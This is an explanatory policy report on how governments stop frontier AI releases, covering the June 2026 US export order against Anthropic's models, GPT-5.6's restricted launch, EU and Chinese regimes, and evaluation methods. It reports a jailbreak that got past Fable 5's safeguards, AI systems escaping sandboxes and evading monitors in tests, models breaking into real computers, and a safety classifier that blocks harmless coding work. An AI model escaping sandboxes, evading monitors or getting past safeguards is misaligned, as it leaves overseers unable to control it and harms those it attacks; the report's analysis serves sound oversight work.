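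The law firm Ropes & Gray sees significance in the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian one such as NIST. A developer may not know in advance whether its model will cross a secret threshold, and the public cannot comment on the criteria as it usually can on a federal standard. The firm adds that foreign developers may hesitate to hand a model to an American spy agency. The government could publish a general description of what counts as too dangerous while keeping the test questions secret, since publishing them would show attackers which abilities worry it most.

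Section 3(c) is the clause that opponents of regulation cared about most. It provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. A White House official later described the clause as a bar on mandatory licensing, but it establishes only that this section creates no licensing power. Agencies keep any powers they have under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also provides that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. The Commerce Department could therefore demand an export licence ten days later without breaching the order's text, even though the demand fitted poorly with the order's message.

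An earlier draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump shelved the draft in May after lobbying by Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg, and said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. Developers could refuse review under either version, but those that took part in a 90-day review could have lost most of a model's lead over its competitors while they waited.

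Both sides of the argument criticized the order. Senator Sanders complained that it was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and feared that officials would use such open-ended orders to gain control over much more than security. Events within the next two weeks seemed to support Thierer's warning.

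### How an export rule shut two models down

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 12 launch partners in a programme called Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic added about 40 American companies, then gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, which the administration approved. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released its next models.

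On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of Glasswing partners with fewer. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the launch and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

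Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards, and Amazon reported it to Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call that White House officials had arranged to discuss something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

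Accounts differ about what happened on Friday, June 12. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company says the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no details. Both sides agree that the company did not withdraw the models at that point. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

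Export controls usually apply to published categories of goods, software and technology, so an exporter can look up whether it needs a licence. This was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions, even if the published rules would not require one. The letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could access either model. It applied "until further notice", and Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

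Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

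A rule about foreigners shut out Americans too because of a doctrine called the "deemed export". Giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it, even if both people are in the same office in San Francisco. The letter therefore covered Canadian customers living in Ohio and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many people also reach the model indirectly, through another company's software or an automated agent. A check at Anthropic's login page would have missed them. Because a mistake could bring criminal penalties, Anthropic cut off everyone that night, though its older models stayed available.

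The export power worked as a control on release partly by accident, because a developer that could verify citizenship could have kept selling to Americans under the same letter. If the labs build citizenship checks, a similar order in the future may leave a dangerous model available to millions of Americans, including any who intend to misuse it.

The legal basis is also weaker than the phrase "existing powers" suggests. Mayer Brown considers two of the department's claims new: that an AI model is itself a controlled technology, apart from its weights or source code, and that letting someone use it remotely is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department took the opposite view of remote access to cloud software. A bill before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, and would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that authority.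 The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, yet the letter applied to every foreign national. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn it.

### How the models came back

In an open letter dated June 14, more than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls and adopt a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Senior Anthropic engineers had arrived in Washington by then, but their first talks ended on June 16 without a deal.

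Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked whether the worrying capability was unique to Anthropic and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process in the 2018 act, what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted, and who would decide. Any other developer planning a launch that summer needed the same answers. Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that the government had still given no official explanation when the members wrote.

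On June 26 Lutnick wrote again to say that appropriate safeguards were in place for some users. He now allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to more than 100 American companies and agencies listed in an annex. He left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense if the government trusted the selected users more than the safeguards. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter's text in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

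He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. In his public announcement, he cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong hands. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded him.

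The fullest account of what Anthropic gave in return is its own. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also stops more harmless coding work. Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

1. It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release.
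2. It will report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and share its fixes for independent testing.
3. It will set up dedicated teams and supply computing power for joint security research.
4. It will work toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation across the industry.

Anthropic presents these as commitments, partly a continuation of existing work, and does not call them conditions of the withdrawal. The difference may matter little in practice, because Lutnick's letter of June 26 had already cited the company's promise to cooperate on "protocols and standards and releases", and the company had little bargaining power while its newest models were offline.

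### The reasons, and the suspicion of politics

Officials, nearly all speaking anonymously, gave at least four reasons for the order. They said the jailbreak opened up dangerous hacking abilities, and they wanted time to strengthen the government's defences. They also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Finally, they thought Anthropic had not taken them seriously. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*), but a source close to Anthropic denied that it had ever refused to fix a problem.

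These reasons call for different remedies. A classifier deals with a jailbreak of Fable 5, but it doesn't stop a Chinese group from using Mythos. That requires giving fewer customers access. The regulation Lutnick cited best fits the suspected Chinese access, but the talks and the eventual fix dealt largely with the jailbreak. Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, so Anthropic had to guess which problem to solve.

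Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no known safeguard stops every jailbreak and that this one was narrow. It argued that no developer could launch anything if the government recalled models on such grounds. The company later tested the reported technique's most serious result, a demonstration of how to exploit one software flaw, and found that eight other models could produce the same thing, including a Chinese model and Anthropic's own small, cheap Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, broadly agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day.

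According to We Got This Covered, a White House official told Politico that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings and that the controls were "a last resort". The NSA and Anthropic could both be right, because confirming that a bypass works does not establish that it gives an attacker anything new. Comparing the result with what older models can do would have taken a day or two at most, so the speed of the decision probably did harm in this case. The suspected Chinese access is harder to judge because any evidence for it is secret.

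The administration may have acted out of hostility toward Anthropic. David Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering in October 2025, and had earlier called it "woke". The administration later blacklisted its models in a dispute over a Pentagon contract. Then it ordered only Anthropic to stop providing a capability that competitors' models also had, and gave no written reason.

Several facts count against a purely political motive. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about every lab's models. The administration had approved the list of 111 Mythos users, and it raised no objection to the June 9 launch, when it could easily have acted against a company it disliked. It also held back an OpenAI model two weeks later, although OpenAI's Sam Altman had sat next to Trump at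 the G7 summit on June 17.

The most likely explanation is that officials were truly worried, and that existing hostility between them and Anthropic made them quicker to see its response as arrogant and to choose the harshest measure. Nobody outside the government can confirm this. The procedure has a serious defect in that it requires no reasons, so an official acting on secret intelligence could have sent the same letter as one acting on a grudge.

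### GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that the White House's National Cyber Director and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the government. A source said they did so because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

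OpenAI complied and on June 26 opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman told employees that the government was approving access one customer at a time, Quartz (2026) reported. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, named after the strongest of the model's three versions, OpenAI objected to making this process routine because it keeps the best tools from defenders as well as from everyone else. OpenAI also reported that Sol had not crossed the "critical" cyber threshold in its own safety framework. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

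CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept engineers in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release (*Scoop*, 2026), and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. A White House official disputed that account, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

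| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| How | Order to obtain export licences, with criminal penalties | Request from two White House offices |
| Who had access during the restriction | No customers for two weeks, then over 100 US institutions for Mythos 5 only | About 20 approved companies at first |
| How long it lasted | 18 days | 13 days |

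The second case went better. OpenAI had shown officials the model before launch, customers did not lose a product they had started to depend on, and CAISI's testers had a clear part in the process. Anthropic had also given the government advance notice and worked with it on testing, so early cooperation alone does not explain why OpenAI was treated more gently. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to wait when officials asked.

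### The framework that only participants can read

Both companies expected the framework under the June order to replace these improvised talks. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from early July that the government was negotiating standards with developers. The reported standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use new models at home and abroad. The White House finished the framework on August 3 and went through it with companies the next day.

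The White House then decided not to publish the framework. The order makes the benchmark and threshold secret but does not classify the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Axios also reported that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune, too, that the White House had no plans to release the framework.

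People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A developer would therefore have to work out both whether its model meets a vague description and whether it passes a secret test.

A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only big companies have read it and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. An established lab can plan for the review from the start of training, while a newcomer may learn what officials expect only when its model is nearly finished. Sacks objected that regulation would protect large firms from small ones, but a confidential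 framework could do so more effectively than a public rule.

The framework's text was still unpublished when CBS News (2026) reported on it on September 10, and there has been no public sign of its release since. It is also unclear whether officials used the framework to review the autumn launches of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's Astra models, how long any reviews took, and whether officials asked for changes. Officials are not known to have repeated the June export order in the autumn. This could mean that the framework is working well, that officials are paying less attention, or that companies now agree to delays in private.

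### What "voluntary" means after June

After June 12, a developer could not count on the June order's scheme being voluntary in the ordinary sense, where a company can decline a request and lose only the benefits of taking part. Sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case, and that test ended with a threat of prosecution. An official then told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. One person familiar with the events called this "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not defy the White House again.

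Lawyers gave clients similar advice in milder language. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq warned that participation might be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The law firm Ropes & Gray expected the voluntary terms to become an expected standard as more companies accepted them, until staying out looked careless.

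The White House can fairly reply that the government has not required anyone to submit a model for testing, that the export power is older than the order, and that no sensible government would promise never to use an emergency power against a company just because it had joined a testing scheme. Amazon also found the jailbreak after the launch, when any pre-release review would already have ended.

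But calling the arrangement voluntary also deprives developers of the protections that normally come with a licence. An applicant for a licence can usually find out what the standard is and challenge a refusal. OpenAI had no decision to challenge in June because, officially, nobody had refused it anything. The order's 30-day limit also does little to protect developers, since an export letter can apply until further notice.

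The administration could narrow this gap without going to Congress. It could publish the unclassified framework. The Commerce Department could also promise not to use export controls against a model once its developer has completed the review and received no written objection within 30 days, unless new evidence appears. Officials could still have acted on Amazon's warning under such a promise, but they would have had to tell Anthropic what the new evidence was.

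## Powers to stop a model in European and Chinese law, and proposals for an international body

When the US government improvised its controls in June 2026, the European Union and China already had published laws that let officials keep an AI model from the public. European law lets developers release a model without prior approval, but officials can then restrict or recall it. China requires most public chatbots to pass an official review before release.

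### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose most advanced abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, the same figure as in Anthropic's framework. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below this threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice may arrive while the model is still in training.

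Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model against theft and intrusion.

Nothing in this list requires permission before release. The developer notifies the Commission that a model exists and can launch it without waiting for a reply.

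A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into procedures. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept and promises to release a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It normally uses outside evaluators and sends a safety report to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release. As in California, the developer still judges whether the risk is acceptable, but the AI Office, a regulator with real powers, then reads the report.

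The main European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, have a smaller role so far, and neither can stop a release. If the Commission asks them for a standard and then formally adopts it, a developer that follows it is legally presumed to comply. A developer may instead prove compliance another way, and only the Commission can act against it. Most of the two organisations' AI work has concerned "high-risk" uses such as hiring software, so frontier developers rely on the Code for now.

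The Commission has to act alone because it has exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose models, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. This spares developers 27 separate national decisions and avoids relying on national authorities, which are often not ready. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point for AI enforcement was, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

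*Article 93* allows the European Commission to "request" that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably expect strong evidence for this harsher measure. The AI Office may talk to the developer before the Commission makes a request. If the developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

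Before that stage, the Commission can demand documents and examine the model, if necessary through access to its source code. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each demand for information to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to evaluate models before release. That power could prevent a release only if officials acted before the developer released the model, because the developer has no duty to wait for them.

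If a developer refuses a request from the Commission, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. A very profitable model might still earn more than that, so for the richest firms the threat of further fines matters more than the size of the fine.

EU law also gives developers protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives them the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks. Under that law, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure. It must also allow at least ten working days for a response, except in an emergency. The developer can then go to the EU's courts.

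### What the Commission has done since August

The duties on developers began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. The Omnibus did not change Article 93 or delay enforcement against frontier models.

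On August 24, 2026, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that officials had been very cooperative until then and now expect companies to be prepared. By early December, no further step was public, including any restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model by the Commission.

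It may not have the staff to do so quickly. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Officials may also hear about a danger too late for a recall power to be useful. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, 高 reports. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

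### China's review before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 17 applies to services offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means most chatbots. The company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC can decline to accept the filing, and a company waits for its decision before opening a chatbot to the general public. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the general public on August 31, 2023, when the first group of companies had their filings accepted.

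The company tests its own service or hires a laboratory to do so. It sends the results and its test questions to the CAC's provincial office, which can try out the service, and the national office makes the final decision. TC260, a standards committee, sets the tests. Its February 2024 document became the basis of a national standard in November 2025. A standards body therefore helps control releases in China, because the regulator uses its document to test services before release.

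The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the state, and the rest include discrimination, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones on subjects such as Chinese history and politics. The limit on refusals prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses all questions about China.

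These tests measure what a chatbot says to ordinary users, not whether an expert could use the model to break into a power station. The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to longer-term dangers, including deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but set no pass mark for them. On September 14, 2026, Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which revised the classification of risks and recommended ways to deal with them, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026).

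The CAC had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. Few of these are frontier models. Products that simply call a model already on file go through a lighter local registration, and the CAC counts them separately.

This procedure largely does not cover downloadable models. The Measures govern services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop AI without offering such a service. A Chinese company can therefore publish a model's weights without filing, but a firm that uses those weights to run a public chatbot in China has to file the chatbot. If the CAC rejected the chatbot, people in China could not use it, but anyone abroad could still download the model. The filing rules were written to control what the Chinese public reads, though officials can pressure a Chinese company in other ways.

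| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Does a developer need permission before launch? | No | In practice yes, for most public chatbots |
| Who tests? | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the Code | The company or a hired laboratory, with checks by officials |
| What do the tests look for? | Help with weapons, hacking, loss of control, large-scale manipulation | Banned political content, discrimination, privacy violations, unreliable answers |
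| Are downloadable models covered? | Yes, if they carry systemic risk | Only when someone uses them for a public service in China |
| Has the regulator kept products off the market? | No announced case | Yes, services wait until the CAC accepts them |

### What the American proposals can learn from them

China's record weakens the claim that any review before launch would cripple an AI industry. Hundreds of services have gone through one, and Chinese companies still produce models close to the American frontier. But checking a few thousand answers is much quicker than finding out whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack, and Chinese developers can publish weights while their chatbot is still under review. Congress therefore can't use the Chinese experience to estimate how long the review in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would take. That experience does support the fear that officials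 who control releases will also control speech, since the political tests come first in the Chinese standard.

The European law is closer to the American proposals, because the Code covers biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. It shows that a legislature can write a power to stop a model into law, with grounds, a hearing, fines and access to a court. No one knows yet whether the power works. To use it, the Commission would have to understand a new model within days and then take a popular American product away from European customers, who might blame the Commission more than the developer.

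### The calls for international oversight

On September 21, 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission's president published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, Stanciuc (2026) put the number of countries at 21 in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The leaders cited AI systems that had got around test safeguards and broken into real computers. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

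Third, they asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The closest existing institution is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check how countries use nuclear material and whose board can report violations to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot shut down a reactor, and the proposed institution could not stop a model either. The statement also does not specify who would make testing mandatory or what should happen when a model fails a test.

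Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reported that he asked for common standards for testing abilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid incident reports and secure channels between governments and technical experts, but he did not ask for an international veto. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that he told the council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

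His company, OpenAI, had set out similar ideas that week in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which calls for complementary national and international standards, with the United States in the lead. Demis Hassabis also hopes that an American body would be the starting point for international standards. In a separate list of policy aims, OpenAI promises to advocate compatible ways of deciding when development should slow or stop.

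Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation systems that would let states assess frontier models themselves, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an AI incident. Without one, a regulator in one country may record a model's escape from a test environment that another country's regulator never hears about.

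The United States, which has the most frontier developers, does not want any of this to become binding. President Trump told the General Assembly that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Russia's representative said that states should decide on controls nationally (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

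The Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto its resolutions. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the UN's own AI bodies, the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to assess evidence and build agreement (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). An international body with power over releases is therefore very unlikely soon. Smaller agreements have better prospects, and the Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow one between the United States and China on AI incidents.

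On November 9, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, the most detailed text so far (Government.nl, 2026). The signatories included Britain, France, Japan, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers also committed to mechanisms for shutting down models they control, including during training. The declaration has no penalties, and the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign it.

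### When one country clears a model and another refuses it

Suppose American officials clear a new model from an American company, but the European Commission finds that the model can plan attacks on hospital networks and asks the company to keep it off the European market. The company would most likely block European customers and sell the model everywhere else.

Companies already withhold products from individual countries. In March 2023 OpenAI cut off ChatGPT users in Italy after the country's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing their data, and restored access about four weeks later. The order dealt with a local problem, so a local block was a sensible remedy. In January 2025 the same regulator acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, but Italians could still download the underlying model.

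A regional block gives much weaker protection against hacking or a biological weapon. Someone in another country could use the American model to attack a French hospital, while the hospital's security staff could not use it to find security flaws. The block could therefore leave Europe slightly less safe. Giving vetted European defenders access while keeping the model from the general public would reduce this problem, and Article 93 lets the Commission ask for a restriction short of withdrawal.

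Refusal is more useful as a way to change the product. The EU is a large market, so a company may choose to improve a safeguard for everyone rather than lose European sales or maintain two versions. Timing matters, because if the model has already been on sale elsewhere for two months, the company has less reason to hurry and attackers have had longer to use it.

When the United States forced Anthropic's models offline in June, European customers lost them too, although no European authority had objected. A developer's home government can block a model worldwide, while other governments can usually block it only in their own markets. Countries without a leading AI company therefore have the most to gain from an international arrangement, and the United States has the least reason to join one.

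Mutual recognition would let one country rely on another's tests or decisions. In its simplest form, a regulator accepts foreign test results but makes its own decision. A 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States does something like this for telecommunications equipment, by allowing laboratories on one side to certify products to the other side's rules. In the stronger form, a model cleared in one country could go on sale in the others. This would save developers time, but would give them a reason to apply to the most lenient regulator.

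Aviation uses the stronger form, but with a condition. Under a 1944 treaty, countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the issuing country meets common minimum standards. This recognition broke down over the Boeing 737 MAX. In March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. The American regulator cleared it again in November 2020, the EU's regulator followed in January 2021 after its own review, and Chinese airlines resumed flights only in 2023. A government could be sure of some protection by grounding the planes in its own airspace, but it has no comparable control over a model running on a server abroad.

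AI regulators are not yet ready for the stronger form. The American cyber threshold is classified, so a European official could not tell what passing it meant. A Chinese filing would contain little about hacking, and an American agency that reviews only cyber risks might have no use for a European judgement about manipulation. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes an effort called Appia to make companies' safety practices work across jurisdictions, which might help regulators at least understand each other's evidence.

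A common test would remove arguments over measurement, but governments could still reasonably make opposite decisions based on the same score. If a model breaks into 30 of 100 simulated networks, American officials might approve its release because their utilities have already fixed the flaws it exploits, while European officials might refuse because their utilities have not. Countries could agree on the test and let each government set its own threshold.

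Regulators would also need to tell each other quickly when one of them refuses a release. The shared repository planned in Paris would hold only findings that are safe to publish, so it would leave out the details of a working attack. A regulator that finds such an attack would need a confidential way to warn its counterparts, and an agreement that the developer cannot block the warning by claiming trade secrecy. Governments could set this up without agreeing on who may stop a model.

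## Whether tests can support a decision to block

Every plan to block models relies on tests, whether a government, a standards body or the developer runs them. A pre-release evaluation may examine what harm a model could help someone do, how well its safeguards hold up, or how it behaves when it has a chance to break the rules. Evaluators have become fairly good at finding particular dangers, but anyone who approves a release is in effect relying on them to show that the model poses no serious danger, which is much harder.

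### What evaluators measure

The simplest tests of ability are sets of tasks with known answers, such as finding flaws planted in a program. They are easy to repeat, but they are weak evidence of whether a person could use the model to do real damage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a more direct method, the threat simulation. Evaluators assessing the risk of biological weapons might ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, with and without the model, and then compare success rates. If 10 per cent succeeded alone and 40 per cent with help, the model would have made a large difference.

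Evaluators usually measure safeguards by how long skilled attackers need to get around them. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, which is a general method of getting past a model's safety rules. With a later generation of models they needed several hours, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The British government announced this result in December 2025, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and added that every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. A rule that demanded unbreakable safeguards would therefore have blocked all of those models, so a usable rule has to specify how much effort a jailbreak should take.

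Evaluators test a model's conduct by giving it a task along with an opportunity to deceive someone or exceed its instructions, a setup called a honeypot. They may also read the reasoning the model writes as it works and use tools to examine its internal computations.

### From a score to a danger

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 in November shows how much judgement is needed to draw a conclusion from test results. In one exercise, 16 people used the model on a research problem about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated the novelty of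 small changes to existing work. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. This is a good complaint, because a company that has not chosen a number in advance can always emphasise the more reassuring result. Here, the time saved had nearly doubled, but the company could point out that the plans remained poor. Any number would be somewhat arbitrary, but choosing it early would at least make people argue about it before they knew whether a launch depended on the answer.

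Test results also depend on whether failures are counted as a share of all runs or only of those in which the model made an attempt. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests on models that had not yet gone on sale. In one of them, models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. According to the Chinese summary in ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), when Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16 per cent of all runs. The 16 per cent figure is more useful to a regulator worried about accidents in ordinary use, and the 45 per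 cent figure is more useful for judging what could happen if somebody found a way around the refusals.

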